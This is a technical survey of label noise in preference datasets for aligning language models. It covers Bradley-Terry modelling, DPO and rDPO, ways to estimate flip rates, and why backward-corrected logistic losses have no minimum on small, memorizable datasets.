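# Correcting Losses for Label Noise in Small Alignment Datasets: Bias, Variance and Overoptimization

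## Preference data, label flips and the losses trained on them

In preference training, developers adjust a large language model toward the answers people prefer. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and records which one they prefer. The prompt, the responses and the choice form a preference pair, and an alignment dataset holds from a few thousand to a few hundred thousand pairs. Some of the choices are wrong, because annotators get tired, misread, or lack the knowledge to spot a false answer.

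Statisticians call such errors label noise. They can rewrite a training loss (the number that training tries to make small) so that its average over the errors equals the loss on correct labels. On a small dataset, this correction causes two problems. The corrected loss varies more from sample to sample than the original, and it has no lower bound, so a model may keep lowering it while its answers get worse. Whether and how to correct a loss depends on how the ordinary losses work and how wrong labels affect them.

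### From comparisons to a trained model

Most of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. In this model, each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and annotators prefer A to B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). That probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

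Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. For each pair of responses, they compute the margin z, the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other, and minimize the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)), which is small when z is large and positive. In the second stage, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. To limit how far the language model drifts, developers keep a frozen copy from before preference training, called the reference model, and subtract β times the KL divergence from the reward. This divergence is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability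 for a response to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, call it a standard objective for training on a fixed set of comparisons. It relies on a piece of algebra. The language model that maximizes reward minus penalty gives each response its reference probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. A language model therefore carries an implicit reward, and the margin becomes

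z = β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ]

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to a response, y⁺ is the response labelled as better, and y⁻ is the other response. DPO minimizes log(1 + e^(−z)) directly over the language model's weights. Training starts from the reference model, so z = 0 on every pair and the loss is log 2, about 0.69.

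A pair's influence on the model during training depends on the slope of the loss, whose size is 1/(1 + e^z). That is 0.98 at z = −4 and 0.02 at z = 4. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that mislabelled pairs often have large negative margins, so the ordinary loss gives the most weight to some of the least reliable labels.

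Overoptimization occurs when continued training raises the learned reward (the implicit reward in DPO) while the true quality of the responses falls. Wrong labels are one reason the reward and true quality diverge.

### Flipped labels and near-ties

In the simplest model of annotation error, each recorded preference has the same probability ε, the flip rate, of being the reverse of the true one. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) use this model in *Provably Robust DPO*, which introduces the corrected loss rDPO, and assume that ε is below one half. Their theory takes ε as known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

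When two answers are almost equally good, a label that goes against the majority is not necessarily a mistake. If 55% of careful annotators prefer the first answer, the other 45% would label the second as better. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) model this uncertainty separately from mislabelling. They create mislabelled data by flipping clean labels at rate ε. In their uncertain data, the probability of each label depends on the true reward gap divided by a constant ω, so a larger ω brings the probabilities for every pair closer to 50%.

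Near-ties alone can make many labels look wrong. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) work out a case in which both responses come from one language model, their rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and annotators behave exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts. About 67.5% of the labels then name the response with the higher reward, and the other 32.5% name the one with the lower reward, although nobody has flipped any labels.

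The model should learn the opposite of the label on a flipped pair, but keep the margin small on a near-tie. Cho and colleagues build this distinction into their loss by treating each pair as a mixture of clean, flipped and tied cases.

Errors can also be more common in one direction than the other. If an annotator always favours the response listed first, only the pairs whose second response is better get wrong labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of asymmetry is harmless to the model above. Swapping the order of the two responses reverses the label and leaves the margin's meaning unchanged, so the two error rates combine into one. In the paper's example, the first response is truly better in 80% of pairs and all of those labels are correct, while half the labels on the remaining 20%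 are wrong. The result is equivalent to a symmetric flip rate of 10%. The argument requires error rates that depend only on the true label, so it does not cover annotators who err more on long or technical answers.

### Bias, variance and small datasets

The clean risk is the expected loss over correct labels, and the noisy risk is the expected loss over the recorded labels. A developer wants the clean risk but can estimate only the noisy risk.

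If a model gives the truly better response a margin of 1.5 on every pair, its logistic loss is 0.20 when the label is right and 1.70 when the label is flipped. With a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the recorded loss averages 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1.70 = 0.50, against a clean risk of 0.20. The difference of 0.30 is the bias. The loss on a single pair has a standard deviation of 0.60 (a variance of 0.36). Averaging over 4 pairs cuts the standard deviation to 0.30, and averaging over 400 cuts it to 0.03, but the bias stays at 0.30 regardless of the number of pairs.

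The expected squared error of the estimate is the squared bias plus the variance, here 0.09 + 0.36/n for n pairs. The two terms are equal with 4 pairs, but bias accounts for nearly all of the error with 400. A correction that removes bias but adds variance is therefore more likely to reduce the error on a large dataset than on a small one.

A dataset is "small" here if its pairs number in the low thousands, each pair has one label, and the model has enough parameters to memorize them all. Having only one label per pair matters as much as the number of pairs, because it rules out reducing errors by majority vote. If three annotators independently err 20% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling, where N responses typically come with N/2 comparisons, with a public chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 models from 1.7 million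 comparisons, more than 26,000 per model.

Wrong labels do lasting damage when a model memorizes them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models that learn the wrong labels along with the good ones, after which reinforcement learning amplifies the errors. Models don't always memorize wrong labels, though. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues at Google ran DPO for one pass over about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, updating only a small set of added weights. They tracked the pairs that another language model had judged mislabelled. The trained model agreed with the recorded label on only 41% of those, against 71% of clean pairs, and its loss on them rose well above 0.69, because the rest of the data outweighed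 them. But the correct labels give much less protection when all of a model's weights are trained for several passes on only a few thousand pairs.

### How many labels are wrong

Papers on noisy preferences often say that 20 to 40% of preference pairs are wrong. Wang and colleagues repeat this figure, citing *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), in which Gao, Alon and Metzler compiled it from earlier work. Gao and colleagues took their range for human annotators, 19 to 37%, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a study in which 58 people compared chatbot answers to 80 questions. They call these people crowd workers, though most were graduate students whom the study counted as experts. Two randomly chosen participants agreed on 81% of votes when ties were excluded and 63% when ties were included, so the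 19% and 37% are rates of disagreement between participants.

The other entries record how often reward models or AI judges disagreed with human labels, from 15% to about 41%. The often-cited range therefore measures disagreement, and nobody obtained it by checking labels for flips. Disagreement is also higher than the error rate. Two annotators who each flip labels independently at rate ε disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so the 19% disagreement corresponds to a flip rate near 11%, and some of those flips must be near-ties.

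For HH-RLHF alone the estimates run from 15% to 39%, depending on the method:

- Song and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro randomly chosen training pairs, each beside a similar pair whose label seemed to conflict with it. It faulted the chosen pair in 14.9% of cases. On the test set the rate was 18.4%, but when they brought in two more AI arbitrators, any two of the three agreed on only 60 to 68% of pairs.
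- *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on all the labels contradicted 25% of them. Flipping those labels improved DPO, which suggests that a good many were wrong.
- Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels a trained classifier finds implausible, and it flagged 39%. They graded responses one at a time, however, and a winning response seen without its rival can easily look like a losing one.

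The same tool flagged 1.4% of one dataset and 48% of another, so it makes little sense to reuse a rate from someone else's data.

Annotators often disagree for reasons other than error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators took opposite sides on 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these disagreements by hand and traced most of them to taste or vague prompts. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants who judged the same pairs again after three days chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, though the sample is small.

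Independent flips at a fixed rate may be the wrong model for some of the label noise in preference data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examined two datasets and found inconsistency that was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Independent flips would rarely cause such reversals where the majority was clear.

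### What uncorrected training gets right

Given error rates like these, it may seem odd that ordinary training works at all. The reason is that symmetric flips weaken a preference without reversing it. Let p be the true probability that annotators prefer A to B. After flips, A wins in the records with probability q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which rearranges to

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every pair, minimizing the logistic loss sets σ(r_A − r_B) equal to q, as Wang and colleagues derive for both reward models and DPO. As long as ε is below one half, q is on the same side of ½ as p, so the better response still gets the higher reward.

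Label flips shrink the learned reward gap. With ε = 0.2, a pair with p = 0.9 gets a gap of 1.05 instead of the correct 2.20, and a near-tie with p = 0.55 gets 0.12 instead of 0.20. The learned gap cannot exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 here, however strong the true preference is.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, which is enough for picking the best of several. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward with the correct ranking also yields a policy better than the reference model under the KL penalty. But this guarantees only some improvement over the reference, and the size of the reward gaps still affects the policy. The optimal policy under the penalty weights each response's reference probability by e^(r/β). With β = 1, the correct gap of 2.20 therefore shifts the odds between the two responses by a factor of 9, and the shrunken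 gap shifts them by a factor of 2.8. Lowering β can restore the correct shift for one pair but not for all pairs, because large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones.

Uneven shrinkage can even reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared. Suppose the true margins are 4.4 for A over C, 2 for B over D and 2 for D over C, and the dataset contains unlimited labels for these three pairs but none for A against B. B is then better than C by 4, so A is better than B by 0.4. With ε = 0.2, uncorrected training puts A above C by 1.34 and B above C by 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.97, which ranks B above A. Nishimori and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every possible pair can appear in the data. Real datasets cover only a small fraction of possible pairs, and a reward model is useful because it can score responses that no annotator has compared. A model too limited to give each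 pair its own margin has a similar problem, since it has to fit pairs whose margins have shrunk by different proportions.

Finite data further limit how much label noise training can tolerate. Im and Li model the two kinds of training example as clusters of embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent text. They prove that test error stays near zero while ε is below ½ minus a margin. This margin shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the number of pairs, and grows as the clusters spread out. Well-separated preferences can therefore tolerate heavy noise with far fewer pairs than subtle ones need. The theorem covers training that stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

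Gao and colleagues found much the same in experiments on summarization and dialogue, using a large reward model as a proxy for the truth. Below 30% noise, flipping another ten percentage points of the labels lowered the win rate against the reference model by less than ten points; above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model won more than half its comparisons. The datasets had 93,000 and about 160,000 entries. With only a few thousand pairs, one label each and enough passes to memorize them, training cannot estimate q for any pair. Each pair's label is a single draw, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows in the direction of that label.

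## Estimating how many labels are wrong

Most corrected losses need an assumed flip rate, ε̂, but developers rarely know the true rate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most annotation noise, but the size of the correction varies widely over that range. The rDPO loss equals the ordinary logistic loss minus the margin times ε̂/(1 − 2ε̂), and this factor rises from 0.06 at ε̂ = 0.05 to 0.33 at ε̂ = 0.2, so measuring the rate on the dataset being used is worthwhile.

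### Relabelling a sample

The most direct way to estimate the error rate is to sample pairs at random, have a careful annotator relabel them without seeing the recorded labels, and count the disagreements. The sample has to be random because choosing suspicious-looking pairs would overestimate the rate.

If 20 of 100 labels disagree, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 29%. The factor ε/(1 − 2ε) is then between 0.18 and 0.69. Relabelling 400 pairs and finding the same 20% disagreement narrows the interval to 16 to 24% and the factor to between 0.24 and 0.47. Noisier data need larger samples because the factor rises steeply as ε approaches one half. An error of one percentage point in ε̂ changes the factor by about 0.03 when ε is 0.2 and by about 0.25 when ε is 0.4.

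Careful annotators also make mistakes. If the flip rate is ε and they err independently at rate δ, the expected disagreement is ε + δ(1 − 2ε), so with δ = 5% a disagreement of 20% corresponds to a flip rate of about 17%. Near-ties add disagreements that aren't errors. Letting the annotator answer "no clear difference" and counting disagreements only on the remaining pairs helps.

The new labels can also be used for training and validation. In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) worked with a million clothing photographs with noisy category labels, and estimated the error rates from 50,000 images that also had curated labels. Correcting the loss raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, and further training on the curated labels raised it to 80.4%. Nobody with a small alignment dataset has 50,000 careful labels, but even a few hundred make a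 good validation set.

### Comparing two annotators

Double annotation needs no expert. If every pair has a definite right answer and two annotators err independently at rate ε, their expected agreement is (1 − ε)² + ε². Setting this equal to the observed agreement a and solving for the flip rate gives

ε̂ = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree on 68% of pairs, the estimated label error rate is ε̂ = 0.2. With 100 doubly annotated pairs, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 0.14 to 0.30, almost the same as the interval from 100 careful relabels.

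The formula fails on near-ties because it counts differences in preference as flips. Suppose that nobody mislabels a pair by mistake, but that on every pair 80% of annotators prefer one response and 20% the other. Two annotators again agree 68% of the time, and the formula again gives 0.2, although there are no flips to correct. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model differed from the noiseless labels. Two annotators who labeled pairs the way this simulation does would disagree on at least 33.6% of them, and the formula would give a flip rate of at least 21%.

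Collecting more votes per pair helps distinguish a mixture of clear pairs and exact ties from a uniform flip rate of 20%. The mixture produces many unanimous votes and many even splits, while the uniform flip rate produces mostly splits near 8 to 2. But no number of votes can distinguish that flip rate from a population in which 80% actually prefer one response.

Errors that annotators share, by contrast, make the estimate too low. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, asked ten experts to compare the same 200 pairs of electronic band structures, for which a numerical score supplied a reference answer. They used each expert's rate of disagreement with the score to calculate how often any two experts would disagree if their departures from the score were independent. In 44 of the 45 pairings, the experts disagreed less often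 than that. Okabe and colleagues attribute this to a shared criterion that the score leaves out. If the score had been correct, double annotation would have counted many of the experts' shared errors as correct labels.

Errors that cluster on hard pairs also lower the estimate. If half the pairs have no flips and the other half have a 40% flip rate, the average flip rate is 20%. But two annotators would agree on 76% of pairs, and from that agreement the formula estimates a flip rate of only 14%.

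### Reading the rate off a trained model

Developers who have one label per pair and can't afford more can try to estimate the flip rate from a model's predictions. Flipped labels limit the margins that a well-fitted model learns. At ε = 0.2, the limit is 1.39, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 80%. The anchor-point method estimates the flip rate from this limit.

Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels with the ordinary loss. They then run it on a large set of examples, which need no labels, and take the example with the highest predicted probability for each class as that class's anchor point. The predicted probabilities at the anchor point estimate how often that class is mislabeled as each of the others. Finally, they train again with a corrected loss. For preference pairs with symmetric flips, the estimated flip rate reduces to ε̂ = 1/(1 + e^z),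 where z is the largest margin.

The method assumes that each class contains a perfect example, whose true label is certain. If careful annotators agree only 95% of the time on the clearest pair, an accurate network's highest prediction at ε = 0.2 is 77%, so the method estimates 0.23. The method also assumes that the network predicts the noisy labels' probabilities accurately, which fails when the network memorizes the labels. A margin of 4 on a memorized pair gives ε̂ = 0.02, whatever the true rate. In most experiments, Patrini and colleagues used the 97th percentile of the predictions instead of the maximum, which makes the estimate less sensitive to a few extreme values.

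The method failed badly on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with 500 training images per class. When 60% of each class carried the label of a similar class, training with the corrected loss reached 68.4% accuracy using the true error rates. Using estimated rates, it reached only 15.9%, slightly below the 17.1% reached without correction. Patrini and colleagues attribute this to the combination of heavy noise and few images per class. At 20% noise, using estimated rates did much less harm: accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 68.1% using the true rates.

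Noise rates are easier to estimate when there are only two classes. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 40% of one class flipped, a recurrent network reached 84.2% accuracy with estimated rates and 84.7% with the true ones. Preference data also have only two classes, but a large language model can memorize a few thousand pairs, so the margins used for estimation should at least come from pairs outside the training set.

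Okabe and colleagues estimate ε from all the held-out pairs instead of only the most extreme one. If p is the model's probability for the recorded preference before any flips, the probability after flips is ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and they choose the ε that best fits the recorded labels. Their reward model fitted its training comparisons almost perfectly, and the estimate from those comparisons was too low. They therefore trained on four fifths of the data and estimated ε on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been held out once.

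On 3,504 expert votes, this gave a flip rate of about 5%. The votes disagreed with the numerical score 21% of the time, so treating the score as the truth would have given an estimate about four times as high. The fit still needs some clear-cut pairs, because near-ties provide little information about the ceiling.

Okabe and colleagues also tested their estimator by reversing known shares of labels, up to 20%, in a separate set. Developers can run a similar check on their own data by reversing a random share η of the labels, which should raise the estimate from ε to ε + η(1 − 2ε).

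### Tuning on a validation set

Another option is to skip estimation and try several values. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained rDPO on HH-RLHF with ε̂ set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The best value was 0.1, measured by how often the implicit reward was higher for the response labelled better in the test set. It was the smallest value they tried, and it is below the other estimates for this dataset, which range from 15 to 39%.

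Their test labels contain errors too, but can still be used to rank models. If a model orders a fraction a of the pairs correctly, and the flips are independent of its mistakes, it agrees with the recorded labels on a fraction ε + (1 − 2ε)a. This rises with a whenever ε is below one half, but the differences between models shrink. With ε = 0.2, models with true accuracies of 70% and 72% score 62% and 63.2%. On 1,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is too large to choose between neighbouring values of ε̂.

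The value of ε̂ that gives the best accuracy isn't an estimate of the flip rate. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, which uncorrected training often gets right. Changing ε̂ also changes how strongly the loss affects the margins, so the best value may be the one that suits the learning rate or the number of training steps.

Comparing rDPO's validation loss across values of ε̂ is even worse, because a larger ε̂ automatically lowers the loss for any model whose average margin on the validation labels is positive. Okabe and colleagues' fit avoids this problem because it scores the predicted probabilities of the recorded labels, which cannot exceed one.

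Clean validation labels make tuning more reliable, but methods that assume a positive flip rate can still do worse when the training data contains no flips. This happened in a simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which tuned each method on a clean validation split holding 20% of the comparisons. PLC-DPO, for example, had a relative error of 0.250, against 0.162 for the benchmark oracle. Any search over ε̂ should therefore include zero.

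### When errors depend on the order of the responses

Each of these methods estimates a single error rate. On average, one rate is enough even when annotators favour the response listed first, because a lemma from Nishimori and colleagues combines the two error rates into one. Let π be the share of pairs whose first response is better, ε₁ the error rate on those pairs, and ε₂ the error rate on the rest. The equivalent symmetric flip rate is πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂.

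The model's output for a pair is the difference between two scores, so swapping the responses in a random half of the pairs doesn't change the total loss. After the swap, the first response is better in half of the pairs, and errors in both directions occur at the same average rate.

This argument shows only that the average error rates are equal. Every pair has the same rate only if the annotators also saw the responses in random order. If a newer model's answer always came first, the pairs where that answer was better would have error rate ε₁ and the others ε₂, and a reward model could learn to tell the two groups apart by writing style.

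Nishimori and colleagues give an example of one-sided noise in which an annotator always prefers GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The lemma doesn't cover this case because it requires both error rates to be below one half, and this annotator mislabels every pair in which GPT-3.5's answer is better. If GPT-4's answer is better in 80% of pairs, the average flip rate is only 20%, but no correction based on that average can recover the preferences for GPT-3.5.

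### When errors depend on the pair

Pan and colleagues argue that labels are wrong more often for complex or ambiguous prompts than for simple ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, accordingly give each pair its own flip rate. They predict it by logistic regression from the lengths of the two responses, their implicit rewards, and their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the language model. Swapping the responses changes none of these features, so the pair's flip rate stays the same and the averaging that worked in the order-dependent case has no effect.

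When flip rates vary between pairs, correcting with a single average rate overcorrects some pairs and undercorrects others. Suppose careful annotators choose the better response 90% of the time on every pair, and that half the pairs have no flips while the other half have a 40% flip rate. The better response wins 90% of the recorded comparisons in the clean half and 58% in the noisy half. Correcting both halves for the average flip rate of 20% gives 117% and 63%. No margin corresponds to a probability above 100%, so the corrected loss pushes up the margins in the clean half without limit.

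Labels alone cannot determine the flip rate of each pair. If a response wins 70% of its recorded comparisons, the true preference rate may be 100% with 30% of labels flipped, 90% with 25% flipped, or 70% with none flipped. Xu and colleagues need further assumptions to separate these cases. They prove that their loss has the same minimizer as the loss on clean labels if the flip rates are correct, and that the estimated flip rates converge if the preference model is already correct. In practice, they first fit the flip-rate model using what the language model has learned early in training, and then update the two models in turn, so neither condition is guaranteed.

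*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) models recorded preferences as a mixture in which most labels follow the true preference and the rest follow a bias, such as a liking for longer responses. If 30% of labels favour the longer response regardless of quality, no labels are wrong on pairs where the longer response is better, and 30% are wrong on pairs where the shorter one is better.

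Afzali and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on data with this kind of length bias. With 30% of labels biased, rDPO's answers averaged 450 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 407 for ordinary DPO. At 50%, the averages were 472 and 418. With GPT-4 as judge, rDPO beat the starting model in 57% of comparisons at the 30% level, while DPO beat it in 36%. The longer answers may have been better, or GPT-4 may have the same bias. Afzali and colleagues' method needs a set of example pairs for every suspected bias, so developers have to know which biases to look for.

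As an easy first check, developers can split a relabelled sample by a suspected cause of error, such as whether the longer response won, and compare the error rates. With 50 pairs in each group, error rates of 10% and 30% would differ by 2.6 standard errors, which is enough to stand out. Rates of 15% and 25% would differ by only 1.3 standard errors, so a sample of 100 pairs would probably miss the difference.

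## Backward correction and why its loss has no minimum

A developer who has estimated the flip rate can build it into the loss. Backward correction, which predates DPO by ten years, combines the losses for a pair's two possible labels so that the result, averaged over the flips, equals the loss on the correct label. With the logistic loss, however, the corrected loss has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it forever.

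### Deriving the corrected loss

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, began with the property they wanted and solved for the loss. Suppose a model gives the truly better response a margin of z. If the recorded label is correct, the margin computed in training is z. If the label is flipped, it is −z. A corrected loss L̃ should average to the ordinary loss L over these two cases:

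(1 − ε)·L̃(z) + ε·L̃(−z) = L(z)

The equation has to hold for every margin, including −z:

(1 − ε)·L̃(−z) + ε·L̃(z) = L(−z)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates L̃(−z) and gives

L̃(z) = [(1 − ε)·L(z) − ε·L(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss multiplies the loss for the recorded label by a weight slightly above one, then subtracts a fraction of the loss for the opposite label. Natarajan and colleagues allow a different error rate for each class, but preference pairs need only one rate because swapping the two responses turns one class into the other.

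Patrini and colleagues extended the formula to any number of classes. They collect the error rates in a matrix T, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that annotators record class i as class j, and multiply the list of losses for all possible labels by the inverse matrix, T⁻¹. The method is called "backward" because the inverse goes one step back through the noise process. For preference pairs with ε = 0.2, T has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 off it, and T⁻¹ has 1.33 on the diagonal and −0.33 off it. At ε = 0.4 the entries of the inverse are 3 and −2, and they grow in magnitude without limit as ε approaches one half, which also raises the variance of the loss.

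Patrini and colleagues mention in passing that the corrected loss is not always positive. If the matrix is hard to invert accurately, they suggest mixing it with the identity matrix before inverting it. For preference pairs, this is the same as assuming a lower flip rate. For example, an equal mix turns a flip rate of 0.2 into 0.1.

The negative weight distinguishes backward correction from label smoothing, a common way to make models less confident. Smoothing gives the recorded label and its opposite positive weights, such as 0.8 and 0.2, as cDPO does. *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that backward correction with a symmetric flip rate is smoothing with a negative rate. With weights of 1.33 and −0.33, backward correction makes the model more confident in the recorded label than training on that label alone would.

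### A reward for agreeing with the label

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues obtained rDPO by putting DPO's logistic loss into the formula. The logistic losses for the two possible labels differ only by the margin:

L(−z) = log(1 + e^z) = log(e^z·(1 + e^(−z))) = z + L(z)

Substituting this into the corrected loss cancels most of it and leaves

L̃(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) − c·z, with c = ε/(1 − 2ε)

This is the DPO loss plus a linear reward for agreeing with the recorded label. The DPO part cannot fall below zero, but the linear part keeps falling as the margin grows. At ε = 0.2, c is one third, and the loss on a pair becomes negative once the pair's margin exceeds 0.97.

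For a model that gives the truly better response a margin of 5 on every pair, with 20% of labels flipped, the two losses are:

| | Correct label (z = 5) | Flipped label (z = −5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0067 | 5.01 | 1.01 |
| rDPO | −1.66 | 6.67 | 0.0067 |

The rDPO loss, averaged over the label noise, equals DPO's loss on clean labels. This average is the sum of a large negative number and a large positive one.

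The slopes behave the same way. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a pair's weight in the rDPO gradient is its weight in the DPO gradient plus c, so it never falls below c. At ε = 0.2 and z = 5, the weight is 0.340, compared with 0.0067 for DPO. DPO nearly stops training on a pair that the model already fits well, while rDPO keeps increasing the margin at about a third of the maximum DPO rate.

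Flipped labels have to balance this push. In the example, the correct labels push the true margin up with a total weight of 0.8 × 0.340 = 0.272, and the flipped labels push it down with 0.2 × 1.327 = 0.265. The difference is 0.0067, the same as for DPO on clean labels. As Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out, rDPO moves the model further in the wrong direction on each flipped pair than DPO does, and relies on the correct labels to outweigh this. The balance requires correct and flipped labels to act on the same margin. If the model can give each pair a separate margin, nothing stops the margins of the pairs it has fitted from growing.

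Anyone implementing rDPO should check the sign of the second term. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the formula with a plus sign and without the denominator, which is the formula for cDPO. The cDPO loss equals log(1 + e^(−z)) + εz, so it penalizes large margins. At ε = 0.2 and z = 5, rDPO returns −1.66 and cDPO returns 1.01. At the start of training, every margin is zero and both return 0.69, so checking the first logged loss will not catch the mistake.

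The corrected loss lacks a minimum only when the original loss flattens out. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a family of losses for which L(z) − L(−z) is a straight line, including the logistic loss and the squared loss (1 − z)². Backward correction adds a linear term to each of them. The squared loss grows faster than any straight line, so its corrected version still has a minimum, at z = 1/(1 − 2ε), or 1.67 for ε = 0.2. The logistic loss levels off at zero, so the linear term makes its corrected version fall without limit as z grows.

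The correction only adds a straight line to the loss, so it leaves the curvature unchanged. Natarajan and colleagues use this to prove that the corrected logistic loss is still convex. Patrini and colleagues prove a version for neural networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. For these networks, the loss has the same matrix of second derivatives whatever error rates the developer assumes, even if they are badly wrong. They add that the theorem does not cover the minima, whose location can change.

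### When a minimum exists

The conditions below are not quoted theorems. They follow from the rDPO formula by short calculations.

Take a set of comparisons that the model must score alike, such as many votes on the same two responses. Let q be the share of recorded labels that agree with the majority, and m the margin in the majority's favour. Averaging the corrected loss over both kinds of label gives

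log(1 + e^(−m)) + m·(1 − q − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂)

The first term vanishes as m grows, so the average has a minimum only if the second term rises with m, which requires q < 1 − ε̂. The same calculation for large negative margins requires q > ε̂. A minimum exists when q lies strictly between ε̂ and 1 − ε̂. Uncorrected DPO has a minimum whenever q lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a single dissenting label is enough to produce one.

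At the minimum, the model's predicted probability for the majority's choice is (q − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂). If 75% of the labels agree and ε̂ is 0.2, the prediction is 92% and the margin is 2.40. If 85% agree, the formula gives 108%, but a probability cannot exceed 100%, so the loss has no minimum. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) gives the best margin on clean data as log(η/(1 − η)), where η is the true probability of the preference, and assumes that η is strictly between 0 and 1. Backward correction in effect replaces η with an estimate that can be 1 or more.

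A similar condition applies to a linear model, whose margin on each pair is a weighted sum of feature differences between the two responses. Suppose training moves the weights ever further in one direction. The logistic loss vanishes on the labels that the direction agrees with, and on the labels it violates, the loss grows in proportion to the size of the margin. Call the total size of the margins S on the agreeing labels and V on the violated ones. The average loss eventually rises if V − c(S − V) is positive, which simplifies to

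V/(S + V) > ε̂

The loss has a minimum only if the share of violated labels, weighted by the size of their margins, exceeds ε̂ in every direction that changes any margin. If the share is below ε̂ in even one such direction, the loss falls without limit along it.

The weighting makes the condition easier to break than a count of labels suggests. Suppose the longer response won in eight of ten pairs, by 100 tokens each time, and the shorter response won in the other two, by 50 tokens each. A preference for length disagrees with 20% of the labels, but their weighted share is only 100/900, or 11%. With ε̂ = 0.2, or even 0.12, training can lower the corrected loss indefinitely by putting more weight on length, whereas the ordinary loss has its minimum at a finite weight.

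### One label per pair

When each pair has one label and the model can give every pair its own margin, q is 1 for every pair, which is above 1 − ε̂ for any positive ε̂. The corrected loss then has no minimum, even if ε̂ is exact. This happens whether or not the labels are correct, because the model also increases the margin on flipped pairs, but in the wrong direction.

The reported loss is then no guide to the clean risk. Suppose 20% of the labels are flipped and a model has memorized every recorded label with a margin of 5. Its average rDPO loss is −1.66, but its loss on the correct labels is 1.01. If training doubles every margin to 10, the rDPO loss falls to −3.33 and the loss on the correct labels rises to 2.00.

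This doesn't contradict the proof that the loss is unbiased. The proof holds the model fixed and averages over possible flips, but training happens after the flips have occurred and can produce a model that fits them.

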